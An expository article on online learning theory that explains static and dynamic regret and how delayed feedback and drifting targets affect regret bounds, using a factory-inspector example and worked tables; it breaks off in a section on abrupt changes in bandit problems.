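# Regret bounds for online learning with delayed feedback and drifting targets

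## The repeated decision game and how regret is measured

Online learning theory studies decision makers who act in repeated rounds and find out how well each action did only after taking it. The field grew out of game theory and statistics and is now mostly part of machine learning. Unlike most statistical learning theory, it does not assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and its strongest results hold even if an opponent picks the outcomes to do as much damage as possible. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the decision maker's total loss minus the total loss that some other course of action would have incurred on the same outcomes. In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage and its use in repeated games to James Hannan in 1957.

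In the simplest version of the problem, feedback arrives immediately and the best action stays the same. Many real problems have neither property. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) gives the example of web advertising, where an engine has to choose ads for new users while it waits to see whether earlier users will click. Users' tastes may change in the meantime, so errors have to be corrected quickly relative to the rate of change. Regret bounds are a natural place to look for how quickly, because they limit the loss in terms of the length of the delay and the distance the target moves.

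### The game, step by step

Take an inspector in a factory who sets a threshold between 0 and 1 each day and scraps every part that scores above it. The right threshold shifts as the raw material changes. A threshold that is too low wastes good parts and one that is too high lets bad parts through; for simplicity both mistakes cost the same, in proportion to the distance from the right threshold. A laboratory works out where the right threshold lay, but its report on any given day comes d days later. One day is one round, and round t goes like this:

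1. The inspector chooses a threshold xₜ, using only the reports that have already come in.
2. The right threshold for the round is θₜ, and the inspector suffers the loss fₜ(xₜ) = |xₜ − θₜ| without yet knowing it.
3. At the end of the round, any reports due that day arrive, each labelled with the round it concerns. The report on round t itself arrives at the end of round t + d.

The game lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon. The labels in the third step matter because delays can differ from round to round. In the protocol of Joulani and colleagues, several reports may arrive together, and the report on a recent action may arrive before the report on an older one.

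The general game, online convex optimization, replaces the threshold with a point in a convex set of allowed actions and the distance with any convex loss function. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. The inspector's V-shaped loss is convex. Two constants together limit how much the loss can differ between actions in a single round. The diameter D is the greatest distance between two allowed actions, and the slope bound G is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. Both equal 1 for the inspector.

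### Static and dynamic regret

Total loss alone is a poor measure of skill, because some problems are harder than others. Orabona makes the point with a guessing game in which the numbers are random draws from a fixed distribution and the player pays the squared error. Even a player who knew the distribution would expect to pay its variance in every round, so it makes sense to subtract that unavoidable cost. Static regret keeps the subtraction and throws away the distribution:

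Static regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

Both sums run over all T rounds, and the second is the loss of the best single action in hindsight. That action is the mean of the targets for squared errors and their median for the inspector's absolute errors.

Dynamic regret, which Wan, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, credit to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich, replaces the single action by a comparator sequence u₁, u₂, and so on, one allowed action per round:

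Dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ)

If every uₜ is the best fixed action, dynamic regret equals static regret. The natural comparator for the inspector is the right threshold, uₜ = θₜ. It has zero loss, so the inspector's dynamic regret is the total distance between the chosen thresholds and the right ones.

The two measures can differ within ten rounds. Suppose the right threshold is 0.2 in rounds 1 to 5 and 0.8 in rounds 6 to 10. Any fixed threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 has a total loss of 3.0, and no fixed threshold does better. One inspector ignores all reports and stays at 0.5. Two others start at 0.5 and then use the most recent right threshold reported to them. One of them receives reports immediately, and the other receives them two rounds late.

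| Inspector | Thresholds in rounds 1 to 10 | Total loss | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.5 throughout | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Copies, d = 0 | 0.5 once, 0.2 five times, 0.8 four times | 0.9 | −2.1 | 0.9 |
| Copies, d = 2 | 0.5 three times, 0.2 five times, 0.8 twice | 2.7 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

The inspector who never moves has zero static regret but is wrong by 0.3 in every round. The delayed copier has a lower total loss than the best fixed threshold but misses by 0.6 in each of the three rounds after the change. In each row, dynamic regret exceeds static regret by 3.0. The learner's loss cancels when static regret is subtracted from dynamic regret, leaving the loss of the best fixed action minus the loss of the comparator sequence. This gap depends only on the environment, so a guarantee of low static regret also guarantees good tracking only when the gap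 is small.

The gap can grow in proportion to the horizon T. If the toy sequence were stretched so that each value lasted for half the horizon, the gap would be 0.3T. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give a similar example with smooth losses. Actions lie between −1 and 2, and the loss is x² in the first half of the game and x² − 2x in the second, so the best action moves from 0 to 1. The best fixed action is 1/2, which is not the best choice in any round, and its total loss is T/4 higher than that of the moving optimum.

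The definition of dynamic regret does not fix the comparator sequence. When the comparators are the minimizers of each round's loss, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*, call the result worst-case dynamic regret and warn that it can reward chasing noise. Suppose an independent coin toss each day sets the inspector's target at 0.4 or 0.6. Staying at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.1 per round, and no strategy has a lower expected loss, yet its regret against the daily minimizers is 0.1T. The general definition also allows a constant comparator at 0.5, against which the regret is zero. Losses can change because of randomness or real movement in the environment, and only real movement calls for tracking.

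Another measure, interval regret, compares the learner with the best fixed action on every stretch of consecutive rounds. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, constructed counterexamples showing that the best possible interval regret does not guarantee the best possible dynamic regret, contrary to what researchers had widely expected. Questions about tracking therefore have to be stated directly in terms of dynamic regret.

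### What the learner sees and where the losses come from

Games with the same delay can differ greatly in how much information each report contains. With full information, the learner eventually sees the round's whole loss function. The laboratory's report provides this because the loss at every threshold can be calculated from θₜ. Many algorithms need only the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the chosen action. For the inspector, the gradient shows only whether the threshold was too high or too low.

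With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. An inspector who sets a threshold of 0.5 and learns only that it was off by 0.3 cannot tell whether the right threshold was 0.2 or 0.8. The name comes from slot machines, and the standard bandit problem has a finite list of actions, called arms, instead of a continuous range. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two arms. The first arm always has a loss of 1/2. The second usually has a loss of 1, but its loss drops to 0 for stretches that fill at most half of the rounds. A learner who always plays the first arm has zero static regret, but it loses an unnecessary 1/2 in every round of those stretches and never finds out that the second arm was better.

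The other distinction is where the losses come from. In the stochastic model of Joulani and colleagues, the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution. Such a model has drift when the distribution changes over time. Besbes and colleagues study a problem like this, where the underlying cost functions change and the learner gets noisy observations of them. Regret in these models usually means expected regret, averaged over the noise and any random choices the learner makes.

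The adversarial model assumes no distribution over the losses. They may form any sequence that respects the stated limits, such as the slope bound, and a guarantee must hold for every such sequence. The adversary is a proof device and need not correspond to a real opponent. Qian and Wei distinguish two kinds. An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the game starts. For example, raw material might age in the same way whatever the inspector does. An adaptive adversary can respond to the learner's earlier choices, as a supplier might by watching the inspector's thresholds and adjusting the parts so that they pass inspection.

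### Bounds, orders and averages

An upper bound on regret guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret stays below some formula for every sequence of losses in the class. A lower bound means that every algorithm has at least a certain amount of regret on some sequence in the class. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee. Besbes and colleagues call an algorithm rate optimal if its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of that minimum.

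Most papers state bounds in order notation, which describes how fast a bound grows and omits constant factors. Regret is O(√T) if it is at most some constant times √T, Ω(√T) if it is at least some positive constant times √T, and Θ(√T) if it is both. A tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. Regret is o(T) if regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows.

Regret is sublinear when it is o(T), which means that the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. A regret of 2√T, for example, is 20 over 100 rounds, or 0.2 per round, but 200 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round. With linear regret, the average does not go to zero. The inspector who stays at 0.5 in the stretched toy sequence has a dynamic regret of 0.3 per round however long the game lasts. Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" when its static regret is at most sublinear, a slightly misleading name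 because the total may still grow forever.

Order notation omits constant factors, which matter when deciding how much delay is too much. Two bounds of the same order can differ by a factor of fifty, and the delay cut-offs derived from them would differ too. An upper bound on dynamic regret is also uninformative if it exceeds 0.5T, because an inspector who ignores every report and stays at 0.5 never loses more than 0.5 in a round. If the target keeps moving indefinitely at a steady pace, the useful number may be the level at which the average loss settles, even if that level is not zero.

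### Counting the delay

Papers count delay in two ways. Joulani and colleagues count from 0, as do Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, so d = 0 means immediate feedback. Feedback on round t then arrives at the end of round t + d, and under a constant delay the choice in round t can use feedback from rounds 1 to t − 1 − d. Wan and colleagues count from 1, so feedback arrives at the end of round t + d − 1 and d = 1 is immediate. The formulas below count from 0, so d + 1 replaces the d in formulas from Wan and colleagues. The difference hardly matters when the delay is fifty rounds, but it matters a good deal near zero, because with immediate feedback a term proportional to d disappears only if delay is counted from 0.

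When delays vary, bounds often use the total delay, which is the sum of the delays over all rounds. Qiu and colleagues cut each delay off at the end of the game, since a report that arrives after the last choice cannot help. In the ten-round example with d = 2, the first eight reports are two rounds late, the ninth counts as one round late and the tenth as zero, for a total of 17. Counting the reports still outstanding at the start of each round gives the same total: none in round 1, one in round 2, and two in each of the remaining eight. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that the two counts always agree. A large total delay therefore means that the learner makes many decisions while much of the feedback is still outstanding.

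The remaining symbols describe how far and how often the target moves. The table gives their values for the toy sequence, using the right threshold as the comparator.

| Symbol | Meaning | Ten-round example, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of rounds | 10 |
| d | Rounds between an action and its feedback; 0 is immediate | 2 |
| D | Greatest distance between two allowed actions | 1 |
| G | Most the loss can change per unit of distance | 1 |
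| P | Path length: total distance the comparator sequence travels | 0.6 |
| v | Drift rate: P divided by T | 0.06 |
| Γ | Number of abrupt changes | 1 |

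## What delay costs when the target stays still

When feedback is immediate, a simple algorithm called online gradient descent keeps static regret proportional to √T. After each round it moves its action a short way in the direction that would have reduced the loss it has just seen. If the step leads out of the allowed set, the learner goes back to the nearest allowed action. Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, build on the standard bound for this algorithm:

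Static regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

η controls the length of the steps. The left-hand term is large when η is small, because the learner takes a long time to leave a bad starting point, and the right-hand term is large when η is large, because the learner overreacts to individual losses. Setting η = D/(G√T) minimizes the bound and gives a regret of at most GD√T. An inspector who works for 10,000 days would move the threshold by 0.01 after each report and have a regret of at most 100, or 0.01 per day.

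### Learners that take turns

Joulani and colleagues credit the first analysis of delayed feedback to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*. For a fixed delay of d rounds, Weinberger and Ordentlich run d + 1 independent copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. If laboratory reports are two days late, for example, three inspectors can take turns. The inspector who works on day 1 gets that day's report at the end of day 3 and works again on day 4. Each inspector therefore plays an ordinary game without delay, but with a third as many rounds.

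In general, each copy plays T/(d + 1) rounds and has a regret of at most GD√(T/(d + 1)). The regret of the whole team is at most the sum of the copies' regrets. This is because the best fixed action for the whole game cannot do better on one copy's rounds than the best fixed action for those rounds alone. The sum is

(d + 1) × GD√(T/(d + 1)) = GD√((d + 1)T)

Delay therefore multiplies the bound by √(d + 1). The bound per round is GD√((d + 1)/T), so a learner with delay d needs d + 1 times as many rounds as one without delay to get the same bound on average regret.

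Joulani and colleagues extended the method to delays that vary. A copy is busy until the report on its last action arrives, and if every copy is busy when a decision is due, the algorithm creates a new one. The total number of copies is one more than the largest number of reports outstanding at any time. If the delays are independent random draws, this largest number stays moderate even though a single delay can be very long. For a mean delay of 10 rounds and a horizon of 10,000, its expected value is below 49 by their formula.

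### Why no algorithm can do much better

In rotation, each copy ignores the reports on the other copies' actions, but an adversary can make those reports worthless by changing the loss only at the start of each block of d + 1 rounds. The report on a block's first round arrives at the end of its last round, too late to affect any choice in the block. The block's other reports arrive during the next block and only repeat the first. The learner is in effect playing an ordinary game of T/(d + 1) rounds in which every loss counts d + 1 times.

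Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin before each block and sets the inspector's target for the whole block to 0 for heads or 1 for tails. The inspector's expected loss is 1/2 per round at any threshold. In hindsight, one side will usually have come up more often, and a threshold fixed at that side's target has a lower loss. Over N tosses, that side leads by about 0.8√N tosses on average, so the fixed threshold matches the target in about N/2 + 0.4√N blocks. Each block lasts d + 1 rounds and N is T/(d + 1), so every algorithm has an expected regret of about 0.4√((d + 1)T).

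For the inspector, that is within a factor of 2.5 of what rotation guarantees. For games with finitely many actions and outcomes, Weinberger and Ordentlich proved the stronger result that rotating copies of an optimal learner gives the smallest possible worst-case regret.

### Why delay costs less when losses are random

This argument depends on the adversary repeating its losses, so that T rounds contain only T/(d + 1) separate pieces of information. If the adversary tossed a new coin every day, every report would be new, and a learner who receives reports d rounds late would have d fewer of them to use. The inspector's expected regret would then be about 0.4√T whatever the delay.

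Joulani and colleagues turned this difference into a general result, which they called somewhat surprising: delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones. Their stochastic algorithm plays a bandit game with K arms. The gap Δᵢ of arm i is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best arm, and regret is the sum of the gaps of all the arms played. An ordinary bandit algorithm runs inside a wrapper that keeps a queue of reports for each arm:

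1. The inner algorithm asks for an arm.
2. If that arm's queue contains a report, the wrapper hands over the oldest one, whichever round it comes from.
3. If the queue is empty, the wrapper plays the arm in the real game, again and again, until a report on it arrives.

The inner algorithm behaves as if there were no delay, because an arm's losses are independent draws from one distribution and their order carries no information. The only waste is the extra plays in step 3. For each arm, these cannot outnumber the reports on that arm that are outstanding at one time, which is at most d under a constant delay. This gives

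Regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + d × ΣΔᵢ

The term that delay adds does not grow with T. Joulani and colleagues also adapted UCB1, a standard algorithm that plays the arm with the highest plausible reward. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and a horizon of 10,000, their regret bound is about 369 without delay, and a delay of 100 rounds adds 20.

The queue argument assumes that the length of a delay is unrelated to the loss. If bad outcomes take longer to report, the reports that have arrived are a biased sample. In *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) quantified the effect on regret when the expected loss is a linear function of n numerical features of each action. Delays unrelated to the loss add roughly the mean delay of the slowest action to the regret, regardless of the number of features. Delays that depend on the loss can add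 √n times as much, or ten times as much with 100 features, and no algorithm avoids this factor. Such delays might arise in online sales, where verifying a high-value transaction takes longer than recording a click.

### One learner and the total delay

Keeping many copies of a learner takes memory, and each copy learns from only a fraction of the reports. Quanrud and Khashabi showed that in the adversarial case a single gradient-descent learner can apply every gradient as it arrives, even if the gradients aren't labeled with the rounds they came from.

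A late gradient gives the slope at an old action. By the time it arrives, other gradients have moved the learner, each by at most ηG. If m other gradients arrived in the meantime, the learner is at most ηGm away from the old action, which adds at most ηG²m to the regret. The total added regret is therefore at most ηG² times the sum of m over all the gradients.

Quanrud and Khashabi proved that the sum is at most twice the total delay. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, later showed that it equals the total delay exactly. With their count, the bound for gradient descent becomes

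Static regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²(T/2 + total delay)

The best choice of step size η gives a regret bound of GD√(T + 2 × total delay). The learner does not need to know the total delay in advance, because it can keep a running total of the number of reports outstanding in each round and reduce its step size as that total grows.

The total delay is a better measure than the maximum delay when delays are uneven. Suppose the inspector's laboratory closes for 100 days out of 10,000 and releases the missing reports at the end of the hundredth day, while every other report is immediate. At the worst moment 99 reports are outstanding, so a pool of learners needs 100 copies and its general guarantee is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. The total delay is 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950, so the guarantee for the single learner is √(10,000 + 2 × 4,950), or about 141.

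If the delay is constant, rotation has the slightly better guarantee. The table gives the inspector's bounds for T = 10,000. The last column is for the two-armed random game above, so only its growth rate can be compared with the other columns.

| Delay d | Unavoidable regret (repeated coin tosses) | Rotation | Single learner | UCB1, two random arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 369 |
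| 1 | 56 | 141 | 173 | 369 |
| 10 | 132 | 332 | 458 | 371 |
| 100 | 401 | 1,005 | 1,414 | 389 |

Even at d = 100, or one per cent of the horizon, rotation limits the adversarial regret to about 0.1 per round, well below the 0.5 that an inspector can guarantee by ignoring every report. A delay of this length therefore increases regret substantially but still leaves the reports useful, if regret is measured against a fixed threshold.

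### Delay as a penalty for moving

Ryabchenko and colleagues showed that the single-learner argument does not depend on gradient descent. Take any learner that changes its action only when a report arrives, and put the reports in order of arrival. Let zₙ be the learner's current action just before the nth report arrives, and let z′ₙ be the older action that the report is about. Then

Static regret ≤ (regret of z₁, z₂, … with immediate feedback) + G × Σ‖zₙ − z′ₙ‖

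where ‖zₙ − z′ₙ‖ is the distance between the two actions. The proof takes two lines. The learner really suffered the loss of z′ₙ, and replacing it with the loss of zₙ changes the total by at most G times the distance between them. This step does not even require convex losses.

The delayed problem thus becomes a problem without delay in which the learner incurs a penalty for moving. The paper's term for this penalty is "prediction drift", which refers to movement by the learner, not the target. Delay has little effect on a learner that barely moves, but such a learner is slow to leave a bad starting point. The best compromise is to take smaller steps as the delay grows. For the inspector with T = 10,000, the best step falls from 0.01 with immediate feedback to about 0.0007 with a delay of 100. Such small steps suffice because the comparator is fixed; a moving one would force the learner to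 keep changing its action.

The reduction also covers bandit feedback over a continuous range of actions. The learner plays a point slightly away from its intended action, in a random direction, and uses the resulting loss to make a noisy estimate of the gradient. Ryabchenko and colleagues obtained a regret bound of order √(total delay) + T^(3/4)√k, where k is the number of dimensions. Delay matters relatively less here because the learner is already short of information. In one dimension with T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the delay-free term is 1,000. A constant delay of 100 roughly doubles the bound, whereas it multiplies the single learner's bound in the table by 14.

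### Curved losses

Strongly convex losses, such as squared error, curve upwards at least as sharply as a fixed parabola, which makes them easier to learn. With immediate feedback, a learner can use step sizes proportional to 1/t and its regret grows only like log T. With delayed feedback, rotating among d + 1 copies of the learner gives regret of order (d + 1) log T. Delay therefore multiplies the rate by about d + 1, compared with √(d + 1) for general convex losses.

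The best current rate for a single learner, which the reduction also recovers, is of order

log T + min{σ log T, √(total delay)}

where σ is the largest number of reports outstanding at any time. Under a constant delay σ equals d. With T = 10,000 and constants left out, σ log T is about 9, 92 and 921 for delays of 1, 10 and 100, while √(total delay) is about 100, 316 and 997. Curvature is thus a great help at a delay of 10 and hardly any at 100. Beyond a delay of about 118 the square root is the smaller of the two.

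Earlier algorithms required advance knowledge of whether the losses were curved and by how much. Qiu and colleagues removed that requirement in 2026 with a learner that combines several others, each suited to a different kind of curvature, and gives more weight to those that do well. It stores the weights it used in each round until that round's report arrives, then applies the report to those weights. Its guarantees match the earlier rates up to factors of log log T.

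### Adversarial bandits and very late reports

A bandit learner facing adversarial losses has two handicaps, because it sees only one arm per round and sees it late. Early bounds multiplied the two. György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the history from a rate of √(dKT log K) to the discovery that the number of arms and the delay contribute separately. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, proved the bound

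Static regret ≤ 4√(KT) + √(8 × total delay × log K)

which is within a constant factor of the best possible under a constant delay. The left-hand term is the usual price of bandit feedback. The lower bound behind the other term comes from grouping the rounds into batches of length d, as in the coin-toss argument. Joulani and colleagues had doubted that this kind of argument would work for bandits, because a learner can try several arms within a block of identical losses. The later proof gets round the problem by letting the learner see the losses of all the arms after each batch. Even with that help its regret is of order √(dT log K). With ten arms, a delay of 100, a horizon of 10,000 and constants left out, the old product is about 4,800 and the sum of the two separate costs is about 1,800.

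A few very late reports can still inflate the total delay. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) proposes ignoring any report that takes longer than some threshold. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so each skipped round adds at most 1 to the regret. If the reports on the first 100 rounds of 10,000 arrive only at the end of the game and all the others are immediate, the total delay is 994,950, and its square root is about 997. Skipping those 100 rounds replaces the 997 with 100. A constant delay of 100 rounds has exactly the same total, but skipping does not help there because no round is much later than the rest, so total delay does not fully measure the harm that delay does.

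The original method had to know each delay when it chose the action. Zimmert and Seldin's version instead skips a round once the wait for its report exceeds √(R/log K), where R is the total delay counted so far. Skipping affects only the learning rate, and the algorithm still uses the report if it arrives. They chose this threshold because the learner can skip about √(R log K) rounds without raising the order of the bound, and skipping that many is worthwhile only if it removes a total delay of about R, or √(R/log K) per round.

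Skipping rounds does not improve a bound that also contains the maximum delay as a separate term. *A Best-of-both-worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2023) gives a short proof. If the learner skips s rounds, the total delay is at most the delay of the remaining rounds plus s times the maximum delay. So √(total delay) is at most the sum of s, the square root of the remaining delay, and the maximum delay. A bound with all three terms is therefore at least as large as the one that skipping was supposed to improve.

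### Not knowing whether losses are random

Delay can increase regret additively or multiplicatively, depending on the environment, and a learner may not know which kind of environment it is in. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki et al., 2025) gives one algorithm that is close to optimal for both random and adversarial losses. It starts by assuming that losses are random, plays all the arms equally often and drops those that look worse. It still tests dropped arms occasionally, because an adversary could make an arm good as soon as the learner abandons it. If the evidence against randomness becomes strong enough, it switches permanently to an algorithm designed for adversarial losses.

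Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret is √(KT) + √(total delay) if the losses are adversarial. If they are random, delay adds only the largest number of outstanding reports times the average gap between an arm and the best one. The bound of Joulani and colleagues used the sum of the gaps, which is K times the average. A learner that has to choose blindly for the first d rounds would be expected to lose the average gap in each of them, and a known lower bound for constant delays shows that the delay term cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

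For a small number of arms and a constant delay of d rounds, Schlisselberg and colleagues report that their algorithm's regret under random losses is at most about √T + d over T rounds, regardless of the gaps between the arms' average losses. The best earlier algorithm for both random and adversarial losses could have a regret of about √(dT) in some problems with random losses. With T = 10,000 and d = 100, these figures are roughly 200 for the new algorithm and 1,000 for the earlier one.

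## What drift costs when feedback is immediate

A learner with immediate feedback still trails a moving target, because every report describes where the target was. If the reports are exact, the loss is small. An inspector who copies yesterday's right threshold loses at most the initial error plus the total distance the target travels. Tracking is much harder when the reports are noisy, because the learner has to combine many of them to locate the target, and the older ones are out of date.

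### Four measures of drift

Suppose the right threshold moves from 0.2 to 0.8 over 10,000 days, either in one jump or in 600 evenly spaced steps of 0.001. Only two of the four main measures of drift have the same value in both cases.

| Measure | Definition | One jump | 600 small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes, Γ | Number of rounds that differ from the round before | 1 | 600 |
| Path length, P | Sum of the distances between successive comparators | 0.6 | 0.6 |
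| Loss variation, V | Sum of the largest changes in loss at any allowed action | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Squared movement, S | Sum of the squared distances between successive comparators | 0.36 | 0.0006 |

Path length and loss variation agree here because the inspector's loss is the distance from the target. If the loss were one hundredth of that distance, the jump would still have a path length of 0.6 but a loss variation of 0.006. If the loss from each mistake doubled one day while the right threshold stayed the same, loss variation would rise but path length would not. Path length also depends on the choice of comparator. In the earlier example of a daily coin toss between 0.4 and 0.6, loss variation is about 0.1 per round, but the constant comparator has a path length of zero.

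Chen, Wang and Wang (2017) refined these measures in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures*. Their version of loss variation gives less weight to changes that are brief or affect only a small part of the action range.

### How much of the past to use

Now suppose the threshold can take any value, and each report equals the right threshold plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The right threshold moves a distance v per round in one direction. The learner estimates it by averaging the last w reports.

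Averaging reduces the noise to σ/√w. But the reports are about w/2 rounds old on average (more if they arrive late), so the estimate lags about vw/2 behind the target. Adding the two gives

Error ≈ σ/√w + vw/2

The sum is smallest where its derivative, −σ/(2w^(3/2)) + v/2, equals zero. The best window is therefore

w = (σ/v)^(2/3)

and the error at that window is 1.5 × (σ²v)^(1/3). With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the best window is 1,000^(2/3) = 100 rounds.

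| Window w | Noise | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.005 | 0.321 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.025 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.171 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.532 |

An approximate window is good enough for the learner, since doubling or halving the best one raises the error by less than 15 per cent. Minimizing the mean squared error instead of this sum gives a window of 126 rounds, with the same exponent. The error also grows slowly with the drift rate. If the target moves eight times as fast, the error only doubles, provided the learner shortens its window to a quarter of its length.

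The average lag is the same if the target covers the same distance in rare jumps. After a jump of size J, the estimate takes w rounds to catch up, and its lag over those rounds adds up to about Jw/2. The average over the whole game is again vw/2. The average squared error is larger with rare jumps, however, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Path length therefore suits losses proportional to distance, and squared movement suits squared errors.

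Most tracking algorithms have some equivalent of the window. It may be the time between restarts, or the step size, since larger steps reduce the influence of the learner's old position sooner.

### The price of path length

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, analysed gradient descent with a constant step size η against a moving comparator. His bound, with the constants given by Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, is

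Dynamic regret ≤ 7D²/(4η) + DP/η + ηG²T/2

The main difference from the static bound is the term DP/η, which comes from the comparator's movement. In each round, a gradient step reduces the squared distance between the learner and the comparator by at least 2η times that round's regret, minus η²G². If the comparator then moves by δ, the squared distance can rise by at most 2Dδ. Dividing by 2η shows that this move adds at most Dδ/η to the regret. The moves sum to P, so together they add at most DP/η.

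Drift thus favours larger steps. With the best η, the bound becomes

Dynamic regret ≤ G√(T(3.5D² + 2DP))

If an inspector's comparator travels a distance of 10 over T = 10,000 rounds, then v = 0.001, the best step is about 0.048, and the bound is 485. Keeping the step of 0.01 that suits a fixed comparator raises the bound to 1,225. If the drift continues at this rate indefinitely, the bound per round approaches G√(2Dv), which is 0.045 for this inspector. This per-round bound reaches the uninformative level of 0.5 when v is 0.125.

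Zhang and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has a regret of order G√(T(D² + DP)) on some sequence. The coin-toss argument shows where this rate comes from. Suppose a daily toss sets the inspector's target at 0 or 1, and the game is divided into N equal stretches. In each stretch, the comparator stays on the side that comes up more often. The learner's expected regret is about 0.4√(T/N) per stretch, or 0.4√(NT) in total. The comparator moves at most N − 1 times, and by at most 1 each time, so a path length of 10 allows 11 stretches and gives a regret of about 133. The upper bound of 485 is less than four times this unavoidable regret.

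The tosses are pure noise. If the inspector could copy exact reports, the loss over the same path length would be only about 10, plus the initial error.

A gradient is less informative than an exact report, but a learner can still use gradients to track the target closely if the losses are smooth and strongly convex. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature μ whose minimum moves v per round. Gradient descent with step size η moves ημξ when it is a distance ξ behind the minimum, so the lag settles at ξ = v/(ημ), where the learner and the minimum move equally far each round. Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020), in *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods*, proved that this value is the worst long-run lag for gradient descent when μ is the smallest curvature. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, the best step size limits the lag to 5.5v.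 Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, shortens the lag in the parabola example. However, one standard momentum method diverges in another of their examples, where the directions of largest and smallest curvature swap every round.

### The price of loss variation

Besbes and colleagues obtained their bound with a learner that discards its memory at regular intervals. It runs an ordinary algorithm for a batch of Δ rounds and then restarts it. Ignoring rounding,

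Dynamic regret ≤ (T/Δ) × (static regret over Δ rounds) + 2ΔV

The product on the left is the regret from learning afresh in every batch. The term 2ΔV bounds the total gap in loss between the best fixed action in each batch and the moving optimum. If the loss at any action changes by at most b within a batch, the best action for one round is at most 2b worse than the optimum in any other round of that batch, so using it throughout adds at most 2bΔ to the loss. The values of b add up to at most V across batches, which gives 2ΔV.

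Static regret over Δ rounds is of order √Δ, so the best batch length is of order (T/V)^(2/3) and the regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). With V = 10 and T = 10,000, the batch length is 100 rounds. This is the same as the best window above because V/T takes the place of v.

Besbes and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate when the learner sees noisy gradients. At the start of each batch, the adversary picks at random between two almost flat loss functions with different best actions. If their slope is g and the noise has size 1, the learner needs about 1/g² reports to tell them apart, so the adversary makes each batch about 1/g² rounds long. The learner then loses about g per round. Each new batch changes the losses by about g, and there are g²T batches, so V is about g³T. This means g is about (V/T)^(1/3), and the total regret, gT, is about V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

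The path-length bound gives the same value for this construction. With V = 10 and T = 10,000, the slope is 0.1 and each batch lasts 100 rounds. The best action can cross the whole range about 100 times, so P is about 100 and √(TP) is about 1,000, which matches V^(1/3)T^(2/3). The exponents differ because when losses are flat, the best action can move far while the losses hardly change.

The table gives the orders of regret that Besbes and colleagues derived, evaluated at T = 10,000 with constants left out.

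| Losses and feedback | No drift | V = 1 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, noisy gradients | √T = 100 | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) = 464 | 1,000 |
| Strongly convex, noisy gradients | log T = 9 | √(VT) = 100 | 316 |
| Strongly convex, noisy loss values | √T = 100 | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) = 464 | 1,000 |

Even a fixed amount of drift V therefore changes how fast regret grows with the horizon T. For convex losses, drift affects the order of the regret unless V is about 1/√T or smaller, which is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds. If V grows in proportion to T, so does every algorithm's regret.

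Squared error in one dimension is easier to track. Zhao and colleagues cite a rate of T^(1/3)V^(2/3), which is 100 in the example with V = 10. The window calculation gives the same order. With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the squared error is about 0.01 per round, or 100 over the whole game.

### Abrupt changes in bandit problems

With bandit feedback, drift adds regret even when there is no noise. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) derives a lower bound from two arms like those in the earlier bandit example. Arm A always has a loss of 1/2, and arm B usually has a loss of 1. For example, 10,000 rounds can be divided into four intervals of 2,500, and each interval into 50 blocks of 50.

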